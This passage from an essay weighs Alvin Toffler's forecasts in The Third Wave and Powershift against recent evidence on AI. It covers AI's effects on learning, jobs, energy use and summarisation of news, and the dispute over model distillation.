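Toffler also hoped that computerized surroundings would improve the brain. David Krech and others had found that animals in an "enriched" environment developed larger cerebral cortices and bigger neurons than control animals. The psychiatrist Donald Klein speculated that children who can get their surroundings to do things for them might become more inquisitive and less dependent on their parents. Klein admitted that this was a guess, and the experiments give it little support, because the animals had more to explore and do, while a house that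 does things for a child may leave the child with less to do.

Schools have since provided a partial test. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford review of research on AI in schools, found only 20 papers with strong evidence about cause and effect. Students did better at maths practice, programming and writing while they had AI help, but the results were mixed when they later worked without it. AI made the work easier and more pleasant, but sometimes reduced deeper thinking. Tutoring programs that led students through the steps looked more promising than general chatbots.

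*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (AI Hub for Education, 2026) reports that the same group had 52 such papers by November, though only five of the new studies of students took place in American schools. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), the economist David Deming recalls that the few good studies available in January showed clearly that AI without guidelines harmed learning. He later read more than 75 studies, which gave him "some cause for optimism".

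Toffler's hope and his fear can therefore both come true, depending on whether the machine makes the student think or lets him avoid thinking. Most of these studies are short and involve people still learning a skill. They can't answer Toffler's question about the plug, because they don't show whether an adult who leaves a skill to a machine for twenty years will keep it.

### Machines that listen

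In 1980 speech terminals could recognise about a thousand words. Toffler reports forecasts that computers would use natural language with ease in anything from five years to "upwards of twenty". The five-year forecast was badly wrong. Software that could take ordinary continuous dictation went on sale in 1997, but it could only transcribe speech, not discuss it. ChatGPT brought fluent conversation on almost any subject to the public in 2022, 42 years after the book appeared. That is consistent with "upwards of twenty", but a forecast with no upper limit predicts little.

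Toffler expected talking machines to help people who could not read. He insists that illiteracy is not stupidity, since many illiterate people speak several languages or have prodigious memories, yet industrial society shut them out of even simple jobs. A repairman who could not read could still replace a broken part if a recorded or computer-generated voice told him how, step by step. The technology for this now exists, and Toffler deserves credit for considering who might benefit from it. But a worker who can only follow the voice would find it hard to notice when it is wrong, and Toffler warns that computers make errors, "sometimes dangerous ones". Employers may also question how long they will need a person to carry out the machine's instructions.

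### A memory that recombines

Toffler's most original idea in the chapter is about social memory, his term for the shared knowledge that outlives individuals. At first it existed only in human heads, where it was small but active, because people constantly forgot, refreshed and recombined it. Industrial civilisation moved it into libraries and filing cabinets, where it grew enormously but became static, since a fact in a book did nothing until somebody read it. Toffler argues that computers can make social memory both large and active because they process what they store. He expected "a flood of new theories, ideas, ideologies, artistic insights" and faster change as a result.

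This is a surprisingly good description of a large language model, which learns from an enormous amount of text and recombines it on request. A 1980 database fitted the description only partly, since it returned the records that someone had put in. But Toffler also expected something close to "a civilization with total recall", and language models do not provide that, because they keep patterns from their training text rather than a faithful copy of it. They sometimes state falsehoods fluently. Like the living memory of a tribal elder, they are fallible, so people still need the frozen memory of written records to check them against.

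### The death of the secretary?

Toffler wrote the second half of *The Third Wave* on a simple computer that he had bought and used as a word processor. He learned to use it in a single session, and more than a year later its speed still amazed him. Chapter 15 describes what such machines would do to offices. After an executive composed a letter, a secretary took it down, corrected it, typed a clean copy, posted it and filed a duplicate. The word processor turned these five steps into virtually one. American offices already had some 250,000 word processors.

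Businesses had a strong economic reason to automate the office. By one salesman's account, an office worker used $500 or $1,000 worth of old typewriters and adding machines, while the average factory worker had an estimated $25,000 worth of technology. Toffler predicted that many of the secretary's functions would disappear and that typing would become obsolete once machines could take dictation. When he told a convention of the word-processing industry that he typed his own drafts, the audience cheered and imagined job advertisements for vice presidents ending with "TYPING REQUIRED". Executives did learn to type, and contrary to Toffler's prediction, many went on typing after computers could take dictation.

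The consultant Randy Goldfield expected secretaries to become "para-principals" who shared in professional work. Others expected millions of jobs to vanish. Toffler thought it more likely that some clerks would move up to more responsible positions while others moved down "and eventually out". He wrote that "nobody knows" where tomorrow's jobs would come from.

Toffler refused to blame computers alone for unemployment. Around 1960, economists had forecast that automation would cause mass unemployment, but employment grew instead. In a comparison of seven countries between 1963 and 1973, Japan invested most heavily in new technology and had the fastest job growth, while Britain invested least and lost the most jobs. Technology and jobs also grew together in the United States, while Sweden, France, West Germany and Italy each followed a different pattern. This is good evidence against the idea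 that machines always destroy jobs overall, but national totals don't show what happens to individual workers such as typists. Toffler also saw that past job growth offered limited reassurance, because office work had absorbed the people factories no longer needed, and offices were now automating too.

Early evidence on AI supports both his caution and his forecast of a split. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption to the American labour market as a whole since ChatGPT's release. But payroll records analysed by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) show a 13 per cent fall in employment, relative to less exposed work, among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The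 timing fits AI as a cause, though payroll records can't rule out every other explanation.

Toffler's clerks could move up from jobs they already had, but these young people were not getting a first job. Both studies also date from 2025, before AI agents became much better at completing whole freelance projects, so that year's stable national totals are a poor guide to what comes next.

### The giant computer returns

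A Fred built in 2026 would have its sensors at home, but a data centre hundreds of miles away would probably generate its conversation. Toffler was right that chips would spread into nearly everything, but wrong to treat the giant central computer as a relic of the machine age. The largest AI data centres, far bigger than Poppel's bombproof basement, draw hundreds of megawatts of power, and a handful of companies run the most capable models in them.

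Toffler wrongly assumed that as computing got cheaper, it would only become more dispersed. He cites an estimate that the cost of each computer function had fallen 100,000-fold in fifteen years. This lets a family buy a small computer, but it also lets a company attempt calculations that nobody could afford before. Training a leading model takes a very large number of chips with fast connections between them, which works better when they are in one place. Running the model for millions of users from one place also keeps expensive chips in use.

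AI is still partly dispersed. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without asking permission. Toffler thought this arrangement would frustrate Big Brother, and it does make censorship harder. It also means that nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. The bills before Congress in 2026 depend on there being a few large developers to inspect, so the concentration that Toffler was glad to see disappearing also makes much of his 1970 screening scheme workable for AI.

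## Intelligent networks and the control of knowledge in Powershift (1990)

*The Third Wave* describes computers spreading through houses and offices. In *Powershift* (1990), Toffler asks who gains power once those computers share a network. He defines power as the use of violence, wealth and knowledge to make people act in a given way. He uses "knowledge" very broadly to include data, values, intuition and even assumptions that people don't notice they are making.

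Toffler ranks the three sources of power by quality. Violence can only punish, and its victims often want revenge. Wealth can reward as well as punish, but it runs out. Knowledge can do both and does not run out, since any number of people can use the same knowledge at once. Spinuzzi (2010) explains in his notes on the book that this is why Toffler considers knowledge the most democratic source of power.

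Knowledge also increasingly governs the other two sources of power, force and wealth. Armies depend on intelligence and precise targeting, and money is turning into electronic pulses passing between computers. Toffler calls knowledge "the ultimate amplifier" in a passage that The Marginalian's *Powershift* (2012) reproduces. This is what he means in the opening chapter of *Powershift* when he writes that a powershift "does not merely transfer power. It transforms it." But the ranking only describes how versatile each source is. It doesn't determine who wins a conflict, since a government that has lost an argument can still arrest its opponents.

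Toffler's evidence that knowledge has taken over the economy is weaker. He relied on the economist Fritz Machlup, who estimated in 1962 that producing and distributing knowledge had made up almost 29 per cent of American output in 1958. Machlup counted generously, including typewriters, stationery and advertising. Cosma Shalizi, in his Notebooks entry *Fritz Machlup, the "Knowledge Industry," and Alvin Toffler* (1996), points to a sequel that used the same definitions as far as possible and put the share at 34.3 per cent in 1980. After adjustment for inflation, the share had risen only from 34.5 to 36.5 per cent in 22 years. *Powershift* still cites the 1962 book and ignores the sequel.

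Those figures are evidence against a sudden economic revolution, but weaker evidence against Toffler's claim about power, because a share of output does not measure control. For example, a shop's sales records may cost very little to collect and still change what the shop can demand from its suppliers.

### The ultimate substitute

In chapter 8, "The Ultimate Substitute", Toffler argues that a business with better knowledge needs less of everything else. Castagna's *Executive Book Report*, a summary by a US Marine officer, lists labour, energy, space and time among the things knowledge can replace. Toffler told the Los Angeles Times, in *Futurist Takes Stock of the Present*, that knowledge was "the new raw material, taking the place of brute labor".

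The Tofflers gave an example when they restated the argument in *Creating a New Civilization* (1995), from which Childress (2008) published extracts. They wrote that people ship bauxite, nickel and copper across the planet only because they don't know how to turn local materials into substitutes. If a chemist finds a way to replace imported aluminium, which comes from bauxite, with something equally good made from local materials, manufacturers save shipping fuel, warehouse space and the money tied up in stock.

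The word "only" is too strong, however. Chemists have known for decades how to extract aluminium from ordinary clay, but this costs more than extracting it from bauxite, so the ships still carry bauxite. Better knowledge could reduce that cost, but it can't eliminate the energy needed to break a chemical bond.

Toffler's claims became stronger over time. In *Powershift*, according to Spinuzzi, he declared that capital was no longer finite. Four years later he and three others wrote *A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age* (Dyson, Gilder and colleagues, 1994), a manifesto that opens by calling "the overthrow of matter" the central event of the twentieth century.

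Toffler argued that knowledge reduces the number of workers a company needs, but that the remaining workers are hard to replace because their skills are so varied and change so quickly. He concluded that governments could no longer cure unemployment just by spending money. A million new jobs would not help a million jobless people who lacked the skills to do them, so an effective policy also had to spread knowledge.

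AI weakens this half of the argument. Skilled workers are hard to replace because their skills take years to learn and the workers can't be copied. Once an AI model has learned a skill, the model's owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. AI agents still fail on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so Toffler's skilled workers keep much of their bargaining power for now. But if the agents keep improving, retraining people will be a less reliable remedy than he thought.

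### What AI costs in money and electricity

AI uses a great deal of capital and energy, the resources it is supposed to replace. Epoch AI, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026), estimates that the computing equipment at Colossus 2, the largest site operating in September, can draw 946 megawatts. Running at full power all year, that equipment would use about 8.3 terawatt-hours, roughly as much electricity as 750,000 American homes. The economist Jason Furman writes in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that data centre construction is set to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history.

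Otto Steinmayer anticipated this problem in *The future as we will suffer it* (Steinmayer, 1991), an angry review for a Malaysian newspaper. He predicted that people would eventually spend as much energy moving information as it saved them. He also complained that Toffler ignored scarce resources and assumed growth without limits.

But Toffler never supposed that the networks themselves would be free. Elon University's archive includes a passage from 1995 in which the Tofflers describe billions of dollars going into them. His claim could still hold if AI saves more in the rest of the economy than it uses in data centres. There are clear cases of knowledge replacing electricity. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that its software had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40 per cent.

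Google's own figures show that its data centres' electricity use rose from about 14 terawatt-hours in 2020 to about 31 in 2024. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed a similar rise in coal consumption in 1865. More efficient steam engines had made coal power cheaper, so people found more uses for it and burned more coal overall. Toffler can therefore be right that knowledge reduces the resources needed for each task, even when total use rises.

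The savings may also take time to appear. *Cyberocracy Is Coming* (Ronfeldt, 1992) quotes the economist Robert Solow's remark that computers were everywhere "but in the productivity statistics". It also reports the historian Paul David's explanation. Electric motors did little for productivity in the early 1900s, until factories switched over entirely and rearranged their layouts in the 1920s. David thought computers might follow the same pattern in the 1990s, and American productivity growth did pick up in the second half of that decade.

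AI could repeat this, but so far the costs are much easier to find than the savings. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Until those gains grow, the evidence supports only a modest version of Toffler's claim, that knowledge saves resources in particular jobs, and not the overthrow of matter.

### Networks that change the message

The networks that interested Toffler most in "Extra-Intelligence", chapter 10 of *Powershift*, change the information they carry. In a 1991 remark that Elon University also preserves, he compared electronic networks to the railways of Samuel Morse's day. The comparison fits their economic importance, but it doesn't cover this ability to change information, because a railway delivers a crate as the sender packed it.

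The simplest network only carries messages. It gives power mainly to the people at either end, who can reach each other. The owner can charge them or cut them off but cannot control what they write. A more advanced network also monitors its own traffic and routes calls around broken lines. This helps the operator, who gets fewer breakdowns and a record of who contacts whom.

A network with extra-intelligence analyses or alters the messages it carries. Suppose a hundred shops send orders to their suppliers through one company's network. The company could translate each order into the supplier's format, notice that umbrellas are selling fast in the north, and sell that information, which no single shop had, to an umbrella maker. This gives power to whoever controls the network's software.

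Toffler had seen a similar shift at the supermarket checkout. Manufacturers once controlled information about what sold, and used it in dealing with shops. As Spinuzzi recounts, bar codes let retailers study sales themselves, including how a product's place on the shelf affected them. Customers then began to give retailers data as well as money. Toffler worried that information monopolies might come next, and chapter 11, "Net Power", has a section on them.

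He gives artificial intelligence no comparable treatment. According to the contents pages of the Polish edition, *Zmiana władzy* (Toffler, 2003), no heading in the book's 34 chapters names AI, neural networks or expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists). The closest is the heading of a section in a chapter about managers, which translates as "The age of the super-brain". The section on tampering with messages takes up about six of the book's more than six hundred pages.

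Those six pages have aged well, because AI models now rewrite much of what people read. In December 2024, Apple's software condensed several BBC news alerts into one notification, where iPhone users read the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this, but its name was on the notification. The BBC complained, and Apple suspended summaries of news alerts the next month.

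That mistake was easy to spot. It is much harder to notice when an accurate summary leaves out the third of four points, because the reader would have to go back to the original, and few do. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that people who saw an AI summary on Google clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits, against 15 per cent when there was no summary. The two groups of searches may have differed in other ways, but the finding fits Toffler's account of the checkout. The publisher still produces the content, but the search company increasingly deals with the reader.

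### Numbers with choices inside them

In chapter 23, Toffler extends his warning about altered messages to politics. The chapter's section titles, in translation, include "Chernobyl in the ballot box", "Give me a number" and "Deceitful databases". A politician who quotes a figure from a database or a model may not know what somebody chose to count or assume. Toffler writes in chapter 8 that much knowledge consists of "assumptions piled atop assumptions", and a computer can make those assumptions look like facts.

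The 1990 American census is a good example. A follow-up survey suggested that the census had missed between four and five million people, and that Black and Hispanic people were more likely to be missed. Adding them would have required a statistical model of who they were and where they lived. The census decides how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives, so an apparently technical choice about the model was also a choice about power. The Commerce Secretary refused to adjust the count.

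Software can also enforce a choice directly. Steinmayer describes Toffler's forecast of a "smart" card for people on welfare, with a chip that lets them spend money only on food, rent and public transport. Steinmayer finds this sinister. A sympathetic shopkeeper could bend the rule with paper coupons, but no one can make an exception when the chip enforces it.

Language models make hidden assumptions harder to find. A statistician can read the method behind a census adjustment and dispute each step. Most of a language model's assumptions come from its training documents, as they did in Li and colleagues' two models, and nobody wrote them down. An official who used such a model to summarise ten thousand public comments on a proposed law would have no method section to read, but could still check a sample by hand or compare several models' summaries of the same comments.

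### Who may look in the cubbyhole?

Toffler expected fights inside companies over who could see which data. He describes a bureaucracy as cubbyholes, where specialists keep information, and channels, through which managers pass it up and combine it. A manager's power comes partly from being the only person who sees several cubbyholes at once. When the pace quickens, the channels clog. Employees were also starting to see information that managers had kept to themselves, and Toffler thought this would shift power to them.

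An AI assistant that can search all of a company's files bypasses the channels. This may help a junior employee who would otherwise wait a week for an answer from another department. It may also help her boss, who can ask the same assistant which staff have been complaining about him. If a salary spreadsheet has sat unopened for years in a folder that everyone can access, the assistant will find it. Who gains therefore depends on the permissions, which senior people usually set. This lends some support to Steinmayer's view that elites would make sure they kept their monopoly of knowledge.

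Spinuzzi raises a different difficulty, which is that distrust spreads along with power. When specialists' knowledge reaches other people, they have to interpret it, and they may get it wrong or reach conflicting conclusions.

### The fight over distillation

Toffler expected companies and countries to fight over knowledge, and Castagna quotes his forecast that espionage would be one of the biggest "boom businesses of the decades ahead". The most prominent fight of this kind in 2026 is about distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger AI model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The developer doesn't need access to the stronger model's weights.

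In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

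Toffler's theory explains why the dispute is so hard to settle. Knowledge is democratic because many people can use it at once, and for the same reason its owner can't sell it and still keep it exclusive. An AI company earns money by answering questions, and a rival can learn a little about how the model works from every answer it receives. The company can block suspicious accounts, but a patient rival can spread its questions over thousands of accounts that look like those of ordinary customers.

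Toffler was less successful at predicting which countries would lead. He expected the United States, Japan and Germany to dominate the world, and did not include China. He also thought that the new electronic infrastructure would make it impossible for governments to manage knowledge "as they once did", a passage quoted in KTH's *Electronic Infrastructure Feature*. China's internet censorship shows how much a determined government can still control.

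The American companies' complaint is also harder to accept because they did not always ask before learning from other people's work. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had found that training a model on books could be lawful, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not.
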